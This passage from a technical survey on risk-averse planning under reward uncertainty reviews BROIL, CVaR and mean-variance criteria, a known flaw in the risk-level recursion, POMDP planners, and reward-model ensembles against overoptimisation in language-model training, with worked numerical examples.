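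BROIL has an absolute version, which uses the return x_k itself, and a baseline-regret version, which subtracts the demonstrator's return under the same reward function from x_k. The planner estimates the demonstrator's return from the average feature totals in the demonstrations. The subtraction lowers every policy's mean by the same amount, so it can affect the choice of policy only through CVaR.

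### Machines and red cells

The first test of BROIL used only a prior, with no demonstrations. A factory has many machines that age through four states, and in each state the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Replacement has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but its cost distribution has a tail that grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.01.

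With κ = 0, the best policy never replaces anything. As κ rises, the policy replaces parts with some probability. At κ = 1, it always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes in the second and third. Brown and colleagues report a large improvement in CVaR for a small loss in mean return. But the worst 1% contains only 20 of the 2,000 samples, and these come from the long tail of a gamma distribution, where estimates are least reliable.

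In the second test, the agent saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white cells and went to an exit in the corner. The demonstration suggests that red is worse than white, but it doesn't show how much worse, or what to do in the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. The agent drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used α = 0.05.

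At κ = 1, the absolute version of BROIL took a short cut through a red cell, while the baseline-regret version avoided red cells altogether. To see why, suppose a simplified case in which the long route, which the demonstrator took, crosses six white cells, and the short route crosses two white cells and one red cell.

| Reward function | Long way | Short way | Short way minus demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
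| White −0.7, red −0.7 | −4.2 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| White −0.1, red −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

In absolute terms, the worst case is that every cell carries a large penalty, and the short route limits that loss to 2.1. Relative to the demonstrator, large penalties on white cells add no risk, because the demonstrator would have incurred those penalties too. The only remaining risk is that red cells are much worse than white ones, so the agent takes the long route. As κ fell, the baseline-regret version also began to take shortcuts.

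Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with two older methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning ignores risk and matches the demonstrator's feature totals while acting as randomly as possible. It sometimes crossed red cells or moved away from the exit. Linear programming apprenticeship learning, a max-min method, plans for the reward function under which the agent does worst relative to the demonstrator, even if the demonstration contradicts that function. It avoided red cells, but it wandered because it tried to match the demonstrator's feature totals, and it did not always finish quickly.

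Both versions of BROIL had clearly better returns across the posterior than either rival. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Brown and colleagues deliberately did not fix a true reward function and measured performance on the same posterior that BROIL optimises. The linear program finds the best possible combinations of mean and CVaR among all policies, so with accurate sampling no other method could have beaten it. The test does show how far the older methods fell short by this standard, but not whether an agent with this kind of caution does better under the reward function people actually have.

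The linear program is fast to solve, averaging 119 seconds for a 60-by-60 grid on a laptop with a free solver. Brown and colleagues contrast this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size, but that method addressed a different and harder problem, in which the reward function is known but outcomes are random.

### Policies that randomise

When the reward function is known, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope. A concave criterion can reach its maximum in the interior, where policies are randomized. This is why the factory's best policy chooses at random whether to replace parts.

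The linear program limits how much the policy needs to randomise. A corner solution gives a policy that uses at most one action per state plus t − 1 extra actions, where t is the number of sampled reward functions under which the return equals z. This follows from counting the non-zero variables in the solution, assuming that every state is visited. Each extra action lets the planner equalise the return under one more of the unfavourable reward functions. Two extra actions, as in the second and third states of the factory, require at least three reward functions to tie.

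The protection this gives depends on how often the agent acts. The factory has many machines, so a policy that replaces parts with probability 0.3 replaces them in about 30% of the machines in that state, which hedges the factory whichever reward function is right. As with minimax regret, a robot that makes only one trip gets no such hedge.

BROIL's score includes the full benefit of the hedge in both cases, because x_k averages over the policy's coin flips. For a mean-variance planner with λ = 1/9, an even mixture of A and C therefore scores 4.25, while either route alone scores 4. If the planner also counts the coin flip as risk, the mixture scores only 3.97, as in the earlier example. The lower score seems more appropriate for a single trip, and the designer should probably restrict the robot to deterministic policies.

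Ruan and colleagues give other reasons to want a deterministic policy. In medical settings, randomised treatment can be unworkable for practical or philosophical reasons, and random policies are hard to evaluate and reproduce after deployment. But requiring exactly one action per state introduces integer variables, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

### Policy gradients

BROIL's linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, and a robot arm has neither. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) replaces the linear program with a policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy's parameters a little at a time in the direction that improves its estimated score.

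In each round, the agent runs its current policy and computes the average return v_k of those runs under every sampled reward function. It then finds the best z by trying each of these averages, which is enough because the CVaR formula is piecewise linear in z. Finally it changes the policy in the direction

Σ_k p_k · [ (1 − κ) + (κ/α) · 1(v_k ≤ z) ] · ∇v_k

where ∇v_k is the ordinary policy gradient under reward function k, and 1(v_k ≤ z) is 1 if the return is in the tail and 0 otherwise. The agent thus learns mostly from the reward functions under which it currently does badly. The method needs no more experience than ordinary training, only more arithmetic on the same runs.

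With few reward functions, the formula puts more weight on the tail than κ specifies, because it counts the full probability of the function at the threshold instead of only the part within the worst α fraction. One of the test tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, had seven equally likely reward functions and α = 0.05. The worst function should get a weight of 1 in the CVaR term but gets (1/7)/0.05, or 2.86. A mixture meant to weight the mean and CVaR equally then puts about three quarters of its weight on the tail.

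Javed and colleagues first tested the method with known priors. In the cart task, the reward was the cart's position times an unknown number between −1 and 0.2, so the left of the track had the highest mean reward and the centre was safe. In a navigation task, crossing grey ground earned 5 points on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. A robot arm had to reach a target near a region that was probably good but possibly harmful. In all three tasks, the agents became more cautious as κ rose.

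The navigation task also showed a failure of the optimiser. The policy trained with κ = 1, where the objective is CVaR alone, had a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the one trained with κ = 0.8. Javed and colleagues suspect the abrupt switch in the formula when a reward function enters or leaves the tail. They got similar results with the entropic criterion, which has no such switch, so the switch may not be the whole explanation.

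### Learning from a few comparisons

The more interesting tests used a posterior learned from human or simulated preferences. In TrashBot, a robot has to collect rubbish from a white area and stay off the grey border. It saw only three pairs of demonstrations, each labelled to show which was better. Being on white ground was correlated with the better demonstrations, so the robot could easily conclude that white ground was itself the goal. In the arm task, the agent saw five comparisons, and the arm never entered the uncertain region in any of the demonstrations. During testing, that region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

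The table gives average results per episode, with 100 steps per episode in TrashBot and 200 in the arm task.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps on grey | Arm: steps at target | Arm: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| GAIL with aversion to outcome risk | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
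| Most likely reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Posterior mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Mean and CVaR mixed | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

The last two rows matter most because both methods infer the posterior in the same way but use it differently. In TrashBot, the posterior mean valued white ground about as much as rubbish, so the robot could score well by driving around. Many of the sampled reward functions gave white ground a negative weight, and under those only collecting rubbish scored well. A modest κ of 0.2 was enough to make the robot collect rubbish. Risk aversion thus improved performance on the main task, which is unexpected for a criterion that trades return for safety.

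In the arm task, the posterior contained no information about the uncertain region, and the sampled weights for it ranged from −1 to +1. Their mean happened to be positive, so the agent that maximised the mean entered the region. The cautious agent mostly stayed out and reached the target about as often. In a third test, on the Atari game Boxing, the cautious agent averaged 23.9 points, and no other method averaged more than 1.7.

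These are much better tests than the red and white grid, because Javed and colleagues judged each agent by what the task required. But they report the best κ for TrashBot (0.2) and Boxing (0.7), and someone with a real robot would have to choose κ without seeing the results. The arm and Boxing figures rest on three training runs per method. In the arm task, the standard deviations for time at the target are above 60 steps, so the difference between 94.5 and 102.0 is not meaningful. The TrashBot safety result is also less secure than it looks in the table, because in a separate comparison in the appendix the same method collected 9.2 pieces of rubbish but spent 2.0 steps on grey, more than the posterior-mean agent in the table. The advantage in rubbish collected is large in both comparisons.

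### Later work

Ruan and colleagues compared BROIL with their own planner, which mixes the mean with VaR and guards against errors in the reward distribution. They used randomly generated problems and the factory, with 100 to 500 training samples, and repeated each test 100 times. Their planner did best on the mean and on VaR at 5%, 10% and 15%. BROIL maximises CVaR, so comparing the two by VaR favours their planner. The result still suggests that guarding against errors in a small sample is useful.

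*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses policy gradients with CVaR over uncertain model parameters. In Frozen Lake, a small grid world, an agent that planned with a single best estimate had an average loss of 11.32. The Bayesian agent's loss was 10.27 without any risk aversion and 10.23 at the most cautious setting tested. Nearly all the gain in this task therefore came from using the posterior rather than from CVaR.

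Other papers replace the fixed posterior with a worst case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers the worst case over all reward functions that the feedback cannot distinguish. More feedback of the same kind would not separate these functions, so any probabilities a planner gives them come from its prior. This is a good reason not to rely on those probabilities, though the worst case also depends on which reward functions are included. Bongole and Zamani (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, keep CVaR but assume the least favourable prior. They bound the regret of an agent that learns over many episodes rather than computing a plan for a fixed posterior.

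### Where the time goes

Solving for the policy is rarely the bottleneck. A commercial solver took 0.6 seconds to solve Ruan and colleagues' cone program with 40 states and 40 actions, and 444 seconds with 160 of each. A specialised algorithm solved the larger problem in 168 seconds, to within 0.4% of the optimum.

Sampling from the posterior usually takes more computation than optimizing the policy. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning proposes a reward function, solves the planning problem under it to see how well it explains the demonstrations, and repeats. Brown and colleagues discarded the first 500 samples and thinned out the rest, so obtaining their 2,000 reward functions required solving more than 2,500 planning problems. They then computed the policy with one linear program.

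Learning from comparisons between complete demonstrations takes much less computation, because the likelihood depends only on the demonstrations' returns and needs no planning. Javed and colleagues could run their sampler for 20,000 steps, but they kept only 20 reward functions for training. In TrashBot, the worst 5% of the 20 samples was a single reward function, so the CVaR term was the worst case in the sample.

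## Planning when outcomes are random as well

The programs in the previous section average over chance events before they measure risk, so they treat a pothole as a small but certain cost. A designer who worries about single bad trips will want to apply the criterion to the realised return, the total that the robot actually collects on a run. Its variance has two parts:

Var(X) = Var_r( E[X | r] ) + E_r( Var[X | r] )

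The first term is the variance of the expected return across reward functions r, which the earlier planners penalised. The second is the variance from chance events under a given reward function, averaged over the posterior. Suppose route B also has a pothole that the robot hits on one trip in ten, losing 10 points each time. Reward uncertainty still contributes 70.56 to the variance, and the pothole adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9.

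Over n trips, the variance from reward uncertainty grows with n², while the variance from random outcomes grows only with n. For a hundred trips on route B, reward uncertainty contributes 705,600 to the variance and potholes contribute 900. Outcome randomness therefore matters most when the agent acts only a few times, or when even one accident would be unacceptable.

Randomising also stops helping when CVaR is measured on the realised return. At α = 0.15, an even split of trips between routes B and E had a CVaR of −6, against −10.7 for either route alone. If the robot makes one trip and flips a coin to pick the route, it still has a 0.1 probability of a return of −20, so the CVaR stays at −10.7. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use the general result that a mixture of two return distributions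 never has a higher CVaR than the better of the two, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The occupancy measure no longer determines the variance of the total reward either. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a task whose first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and whose second step lets the agent choose a reward of 0 or 1. If the agent chooses 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, its total is always 1. If it repeats the first reward, its total is 0 or 2. Both policies choose each action half the time, so they have the same occupancy measure, but the variances of their totals are 0 and 1.

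### Plans that the agent abandons

Risk-averse agents can also abandon a plan partway through. In the earlier coin example, an agent that maximizes the average of the worst half of its outcomes gets 10 points on heads, and on tails chooses between a sure 4 and an 80% chance of 6. Before the flip, it plans to gamble if the coin lands tails, because the worst half of its outcomes would then average 4.8 points instead of 4. Once the coin has landed tails, it takes the sure 4, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages only 3.6.

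This is a failure of time consistency, and it comes from violating the independence axiom. At the start, the tails branch is exactly the worst half of the future, so the agent averages over all of it and is in effect risk-neutral about outcomes within it. Once tails has come up, the agent averages over only the worst half of the remaining outcomes, so it becomes cautious again.

Variance penalties cause the same problem. In the two-step task with λ = 3, always taking the second point gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Taking it only after a first reward of 0 scores 1. The agent therefore plans to decline the second point if the first reward is 1. But once it has received that reward, the first step no longer contributes any variance, so it takes the point. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that an agent that sticks to such a plan may seek losses after unexpectedly large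 early rewards.

The entropic criterion is an exception, at least without discounting. The score of the whole coin gamble rises whenever the score of the tails branch rises, so the best choice after tails is also the best choice to plan before the flip.

For the other criteria, one remedy is to commit to the first plan. The agent then gets the best score as judged at the start, 4.8 in the example. But it has to act against the preference it would have if it started afresh after tails, and remember enough of the past to know what it had planned. A robot that replans from scratch at every step breaks this commitment, even if nobody intended it to.

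The other remedy is to apply the risk measure anew at each step, which gives nested or iterated CVaR:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · CVaR_α[ V(s′) ] }

Here V(s′) is the value of the random next state. In the coin example, the agent values the tails branch at 4 and the whole gamble also at 4, the worst half of 10 and 4. It plans to refuse the gamble and then does so. Ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can find such a policy.

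The drawback of nested CVaR is that its caution compounds over steps. Suppose each of ten steps pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The mean total is 5, and the worst half of the totals averages 3.77. Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 values each step at the average of its worst half, which is 0, so it values the whole sequence at 0. The agent would give up all ten steps for any positive payment, as though it were sure to get 0 on every one, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Setting α to 0.5 at each step is therefore not the same as using the average of the worst half of runs, and there is no simple rule for converting a per-step α into an α for the total.

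Which remedy is better depends on what the designer means by risk. If the designer cares about the total reward at the end of a run, committing to the first plan addresses that directly. Nested CVaR is more suitable if someone may judge the agent, or switch it off, at any point during the run. For most robots, the total seems closer to what people care about, but it is unfortunately much harder to plan for.

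### Why mean-variance planning is hard

The mean-variance problem is a convex quadratic program when rewards are uncertain and transitions are known. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that it becomes NP-hard when it uses the variance of the realised return, even if the reward function is known.

Their proof starts from the puzzle of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. The list 5, 4, 3 and 2 can, since 5 + 2 = 4 + 3. With long lists of large numbers, the puzzle is NP-hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis turn any such list into a planning problem. With probability one half, the run ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that number of points.

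A policy has zero variance only if its total reward is the same in every run. Half of all runs end with 0, so the total must be 0 in the other half too, and the gains must exactly cancel the losses. That is possible only if the numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. A fast method for finding zero-variance policies would therefore solve the puzzle.

The puzzle is hard only when the numbers are large, so pseudopolynomial algorithms are still possible. Their running time grows with the size of the numbers, not just with how many digits they have. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give several. They add the reward collected so far to the state. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and a run has T steps, each original state becomes at most 2KT + 1 states. With 100 states, 50 steps and K = 10, that makes about 100,000 states, which is manageable.

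In the enlarged problem, both the mean total and the mean squared total are linear in how often the policy visits each state. A linear program can therefore find the smallest mean square for any required mean, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance. Repeating this over a fine grid of means traces an approximate frontier. Other rewards are first rounded to multiples of a small unit. The paper gives no exact method of this kind for the general problem of keeping the variance below a limit.

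Remembering past rewards improves the policy and also makes the problem easier. If the policy may depend only on the time and the current state, the problem stays NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this by encoding logic puzzles in which each variable must be true or false. A policy that cannot remember how it reached a variable's state has to treat that variable the same way every time, as a solution to the puzzle must.

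More recent algorithms use the fact that a variance is the smallest mean squared distance from any fixed number y:

Var(X) = min over y of E[(X − y)²]

Maximising the mean minus λ times the variance is therefore the same as maximising E[X − λ(X − y)²] over both the policy and y. For a fixed y this is an ordinary expected utility. In *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Xia and Ma (2023) point out that this resembles the formula for CVaR, which also has one extra number to optimise.

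Xia and Yu find the best policy for the current y by dynamic programming, with accumulated reward in the state, then set y to that policy's mean and repeat. The process stops after finitely many rounds, but it may stop at a suboptimal policy. For example, with λ = 0.105, the delivery robot's route A scores 4 and route C scores 4.055. If y starts at 4, the mean of A, then A still scores 4 but C scores only 5 − 0.105 × (9 + 1) = 3.95, so the algorithm stays with A. It would find C if y started at 5.

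Xia and Yu give a condition that rules out such traps and show that the standard problem of investing over several periods meets it. In their experiments, the algorithm found the global optimum for investment and queue control, but only local optima for inventory management.

Xia and Ma guarantee a global optimum when the penalty is on the long-run variance of the reward at each step, rather than the variance of the total. A machine that alternates between 0 and 2 points has a per-step variance of 1, though its total after 100 steps is always 100. Their algorithm needs no record of past rewards, and finds the optimum by repeatedly discarding groups of policies shown to be worse. The method suits a process that should run smoothly, such as a power supply, better than a robot whose owner cares about the final total.

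### A running target for CVaR

The same enlargement of the state works for CVaR. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 how to apply dynamic programming to Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula by rearranging it as

max over z of { z − (1/α) · min over π of E[(z − X)₊] }

For a fixed target z, the planner minimises the expected shortfall below z. It can do this step by step if the state includes the remaining target, z minus the reward so far. An outer search then finds the best z.

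In the coin example, z = 6 is an optimal target. After tails, the gamble falls short of the target by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on average and the sure 4 falls short by 2, so an agent that remembers its target gambles as planned. The agent reverses its plan only if it picks a new target after the flip.

This method is correct, but the remaining target can be any real number, so the planner needs a large table or an approximation. Planning is even harder when the reward function is uncertain, because the robot usually cannot observe how much reward it has collected. It would need a running total for each sampled reward function, or for each feature if the reward is linear in features.

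### The risk-level method and its refutation

In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed a recursion that tracks a number between 0 and 1 instead of an unbounded target. It uses the opponent from the dual form of CVaR, who may raise any probability by a factor of at most 1/α. The state includes a risk level y, which starts at α and measures how much of this power the opponent still has. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, set out the recursion, which without discounting is

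V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y · ξ(s′)) }

At each step the opponent multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, chosen so that the new probabilities sum to 1. It multiplies the risk level y by the same factor. In the coin example, the opponent doubles the probability of tails, and the level there rises from 0.5 to 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, so the recursion correctly values the gamble at 4.8.

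Many later algorithms adopted this recursion, and several papers claimed to prove that it finds the best policy if the grid of risk levels is fine enough. Hau and colleagues showed that the recursion can fail however fine the grid is.

Their counterexample has a single decision. An agent starts with equal probability in one of two states, which we can call the depot and the yard. In the depot, it gets 10 points. In the yard, it can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. The tail fraction is 0.5.

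The right answer is easy to calculate. With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes is the 0 in the yard, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of a 0.2 probability of −50 and another 0.3 at 10:

(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14

The agent should therefore play safe, and its best CVaR is 0.

In the recursion, the opponent first chooses the altered probability of the yard, anywhere from 0 to 1. In this example the risk level in the yard equals that probability. The values are:

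| Altered probability of the yard | Gamble | Safe action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The CVaR of each action is the lowest value in its column, −14 for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. The recursion instead takes the higher value in each row and then the lowest of those, which gives 4, a value no policy achieves. It overstates the CVaR because it lets the agent see the opponent's choice before picking an action, whereas a real agent has to commit to an action and then face the worst case for that action. In the recursion, the agent gambles for an average of 40 if the opponent moves all the probability to the yard, and plays safe if the opponent chooses 0.4, the worst case for the gamble.

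The two actions tie at 0.6, where the recursion settles. An agent that follows the recursion and breaks the tie by gambling gets a CVaR of −14, while its planner reports 4.

Hau and colleagues list several published methods that the counterexample undermines, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles. They also found that a similar recursion for entropic value-at-risk, a coherent measure related to the entropic criterion, can give the wrong score even for a fixed policy. The CVaR recursion still evaluates a fixed policy correctly, provided that the policy's actions don't depend on the risk level. They suspect that this is why nobody noticed the error sooner. Methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected.

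VaR has a correct recursion of the same kind. The recursion takes a maximum over the ways of dividing the risk level among the next states, and a planner can swap that maximum with the maximum over actions without changing the result. This reverses the earlier finding for uncertain rewards, where CVaR led to a linear program and VaR was NP-hard.

### No single policy for every risk level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to how the recursion evaluates policies that react to the risk level. They proved that the recursion never underestimates such a policy's CVaR, and they identified exactly when it gives an overestimate.

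A version of the counterexample has a third action in the yard. For α = 0.5, the recursion produces a policy that takes the safe action at risk levels up to 0.5 and gambles above that. An agent following this policy reaches the yard at level 0.5 and takes the safe action. The true worst case for the safe action puts all the probability on the yard, which would raise the level there to 1. But the policy would gamble at level 1, so the recursion never combines the safe action with its own worst case, and the score is too high.

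Godbout and Durand show that, for deterministic policies, a single table of actions indexed by state and risk level cannot in general provide the best policy for every α. That such a table seemed possible was one attraction of the risk-level method. In their example, the agent should play safe if α starts at 0.25, take the third action if it starts at 0.5, and gamble if it starts at 0.75. In all three cases the risk level on reaching the yard is 0.5, so the table would need three different actions in the same entry. A better algorithm for filling in the table would not resolve this conflict.

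They advise training a separate policy for each risk level, and describe the older accumulated-reward method as having the same restriction. That seems too pessimistic, because the expected shortfall below a target doesn't depend on the risk level α. One table indexed by state and remaining target contains the best action for every target, and α matters only for choosing the initial target.

### One budget for both kinds of uncertainty

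Rigter and colleagues used the risk-level method to guard against both an uncertain model and bad luck. They assume a known reward function and unknown transition probabilities. In their model, a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the agent has a prior over the transition probabilities, updates it as it acts, and treats its history as part of the state. The agent optimizes the CVaR of the total return, which varies with both the model and chance.

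For any fixed policy, they show that this CVaR is the mean return against an opponent that can make bad models, and bad luck within a model, more probable, subject to one shared limit. At α = 0.05, the opponent can make any run at most 20 times as probable. For example, it might make a bad model five times as probable and bad luck within that model four times as probable, since 5 × 4 = 20. The designer doesn't have to choose separate levels of caution for the two kinds of uncertainty, which fits the view of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord that an agent should treat both alike.

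Rigter and colleagues find a policy by setting up a game between the agent and this opponent. They solve the game approximately by tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They tested this method on a betting game with an unknown chance of winning and on a driving task with unknown traffic. Each figure below comes from 2,000 runs, with the cautious planners set to α = 0.2.

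| Planner | Betting: CVaR | Betting: mean | Driving: CVaR | Driving: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search against the opponent | 20.1 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Risk-level recursion on the average model | 19.3 | 39.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| Policy gradient for CVaR | 19.9 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| Maximising the mean | 17.1 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

The standard errors of the betting CVaRs are about 1 point, so the three cautious planners are indistinguishable there. In the driving task, the tree search clearly has the best CVaR, but it loses 12 points of mean return. The policy gradient method achieves half of the CVaR improvement and loses half a point of mean return, a tradeoff many designers would prefer.

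Planning with the average model failed badly when the tail was small. In the betting game at α = 0.03, the tree search almost stopped betting and kept nearly all of its initial 10 units of money, while the recursion on the average model had a CVaR of 0. The average model left out the possibility that the odds were bad for the whole game.

The counterexample undermines part of this work. The agent in the game can see the remaining risk level, so it has the same advantage as in the yard, and the game's value can exceed any CVaR that a real policy achieves. The result for fixed policies still holds. The test results also hold, because Rigter and colleagues measured CVaR on simulated runs rather than taking it from the recursion. But they call the betting results near-optimal by comparison with a slower planner that uses the same recursion, so nobody knows how far either planner is from the true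 optimum.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the recursion's problem by using a nested measure. At each step they apply CVaR to the posterior over models and average over outcome randomness. They prove that, for a fixed policy with known rewards, this method underestimates the value on average. The underestimate shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. Before discounting, each step subtracts about 2.06 posterior standard deviations of the expected next value at α = 0.05, and about 0.80 at α = 0.5.

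The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns, without any change to α. Wang and Zhou also prove that their learning agent's average regret over the time it spends acting tends to zero.

This approach has two drawbacks for an agent that is unsure of its reward function. First, the nested measure treats the model as if it were redrawn at every step, so it ignores hedges, as the per-step worst case did in Lavaland. Second, the agent's caution fades only if it gets relevant data. A robot that drives over the unfamiliar ground many times will learn how long the trip takes, but not how much people mind it driving there.

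### When the agent cannot see the state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only noisy observations of the state, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapts three standard planners to nested CVaR. It uses costs instead of rewards, so lower figures are better.

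Two of the planners were tested at α = 0.1 on LaserTag, a pursuit game, and LightDark, a navigation task where observation quality depends on position. Each result is an average over 200 runs.

| Planner | LaserTag, average version | LaserTag, nested CVaR version | LightDark, average version | LightDark, nested CVaR version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 15.06 | 12.47 | 25.73 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW | 26.04 | 16.33 | 37.68 | 18.52 |

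The reductions range from 17% to 51%, but they are reductions in nested CVaR, the quantity that the new versions minimise, and do not show how the average cost changed. The estimates are also crude, because they use a three-step lookahead with five samples at each step, and the worst tenth of five samples is just the worst one.

Pariente and Indelman prove that their estimates converge as the number of samples grows. But their error bound includes powers of 1/α that increase with the number of steps. For α = 0.1 and ten steps, the largest power is 10⁹, so with any realistic number of samples the bound is larger than the whole range of possible costs.

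Their later paper, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), replaces nested CVaR because it needs specially designed planners and averages the immediate cost over the states the agent might be in, which can hide a dangerous one. The new criterion takes the CVaR of the immediate cost over those states at each step, then adds up the results and averages over possible futures as usual. Any existing planner can use the new costs without other changes. The error from sampling possible futures no longer depends on α. Approximating the belief by a finite set of sampled states adds an error with a single factor of 1/α, which does not compound.

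These criteria can give opposite advice about the same danger. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of stepping onto a spot that costs it 100 points, and it can do nothing about this. A sensor could tell it where it is just before the cost falls due. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the scores are:

| Criterion | Cost without the sensor | Cost with the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Nested CVaR | 5 | 50 |
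| CVaR of each step's cost | 50 | 5 |
| CVaR of the realised total | 50 | 50 |

Nested CVaR penalises the risk of moving to a bad belief. Without the sensor, the belief is the same in every case, so nested CVaR measures no risk, and the robot would sacrifice up to 45 points to leave the sensor off. The per-step version penalises the risk from hidden states, and the robot would sacrifice up to 45 points to switch the sensor on, although the reading cannot prevent any harm. The sensor's true value here is zero, and of the three CVaR criteria, only the one applied to the realised total gives that value.

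An unknown reward function is like a hidden part of the state that never changes. If the delivery robot gets no evidence about the unfamiliar ground, its belief about the reward function stays fixed. Nested CVaR then scores route B at its mean of 5.2 for every α, so the robot takes B, as a risk-neutral robot would. With the per-step version at α = 0.2, each metre of unfamiliar ground counts as −1 point. Routes A, B and C then score 4, −6 and 1, and the robot takes A. These scores equal the routes' ordinary CVaRs because a single unknown weight applies to every metre, so no part of a route can offset another.

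## Uncertain reward models in the training of language models

In the training of a language model, the policy is the language model itself, and the candidate reward functions are other neural networks. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, then fit a reward model so that the preferred answer tends to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training then adjusts the language model to maximise

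average reward − b · KL(policy, reference)

The reference is usually a copy of the model from before this stage, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and b sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/b), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer that scores half a point too high therefore becomes about 150 times as likely as it should be, relative to other answers, when b = 0.1, and about 12 times when b = 0.2.

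*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed the effect of such errors. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a "gold" reward model provided the labels instead, and other reward models were trained on them. Optimising hard against one of these trained models eventually lowered the gold score, an effect called overoptimisation. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises with the square root of the divergence from the starting model and then declines. Researchers later found the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

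### Combining several scores

Developers rarely have a full posterior over reward models, so they usually substitute an ensemble of several models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the ensemble's scores for an answer into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. These correspond to the posterior mean, the worst case and the mean-variance criterion. With five equally weighted models, CVaR would add little because it equals the minimum for any α up to 0.2.

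Suppose five reward models score a plain answer and a padded one.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Padded | 5.0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.22 |

The padded answer ranks first by the mean because of a single score of 5, while the plain answer ranks first under the other two rules. The variance penalty treats that high score as a risk. This was a fault when the delivery robot's route D had an unusually good return, but it is easier to defend here. Training searches through a vast number of answers for high scores, so a 5 from only one model is more likely to be an error found by the search than a merit that the other four scores don't reflect.

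All three rules work on one answer at a time, so the minimum can be more pessimistic overall than any single reward model, like the per-step worst case in Lavaland. Taking the minimum makes sense if a single bad answer matters in itself, but it is too cautious if the aim is good average quality.

### The first tests

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of answers, and in their main tests they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five members, which differed only in the initial values of their output layer and the order of the training data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards.

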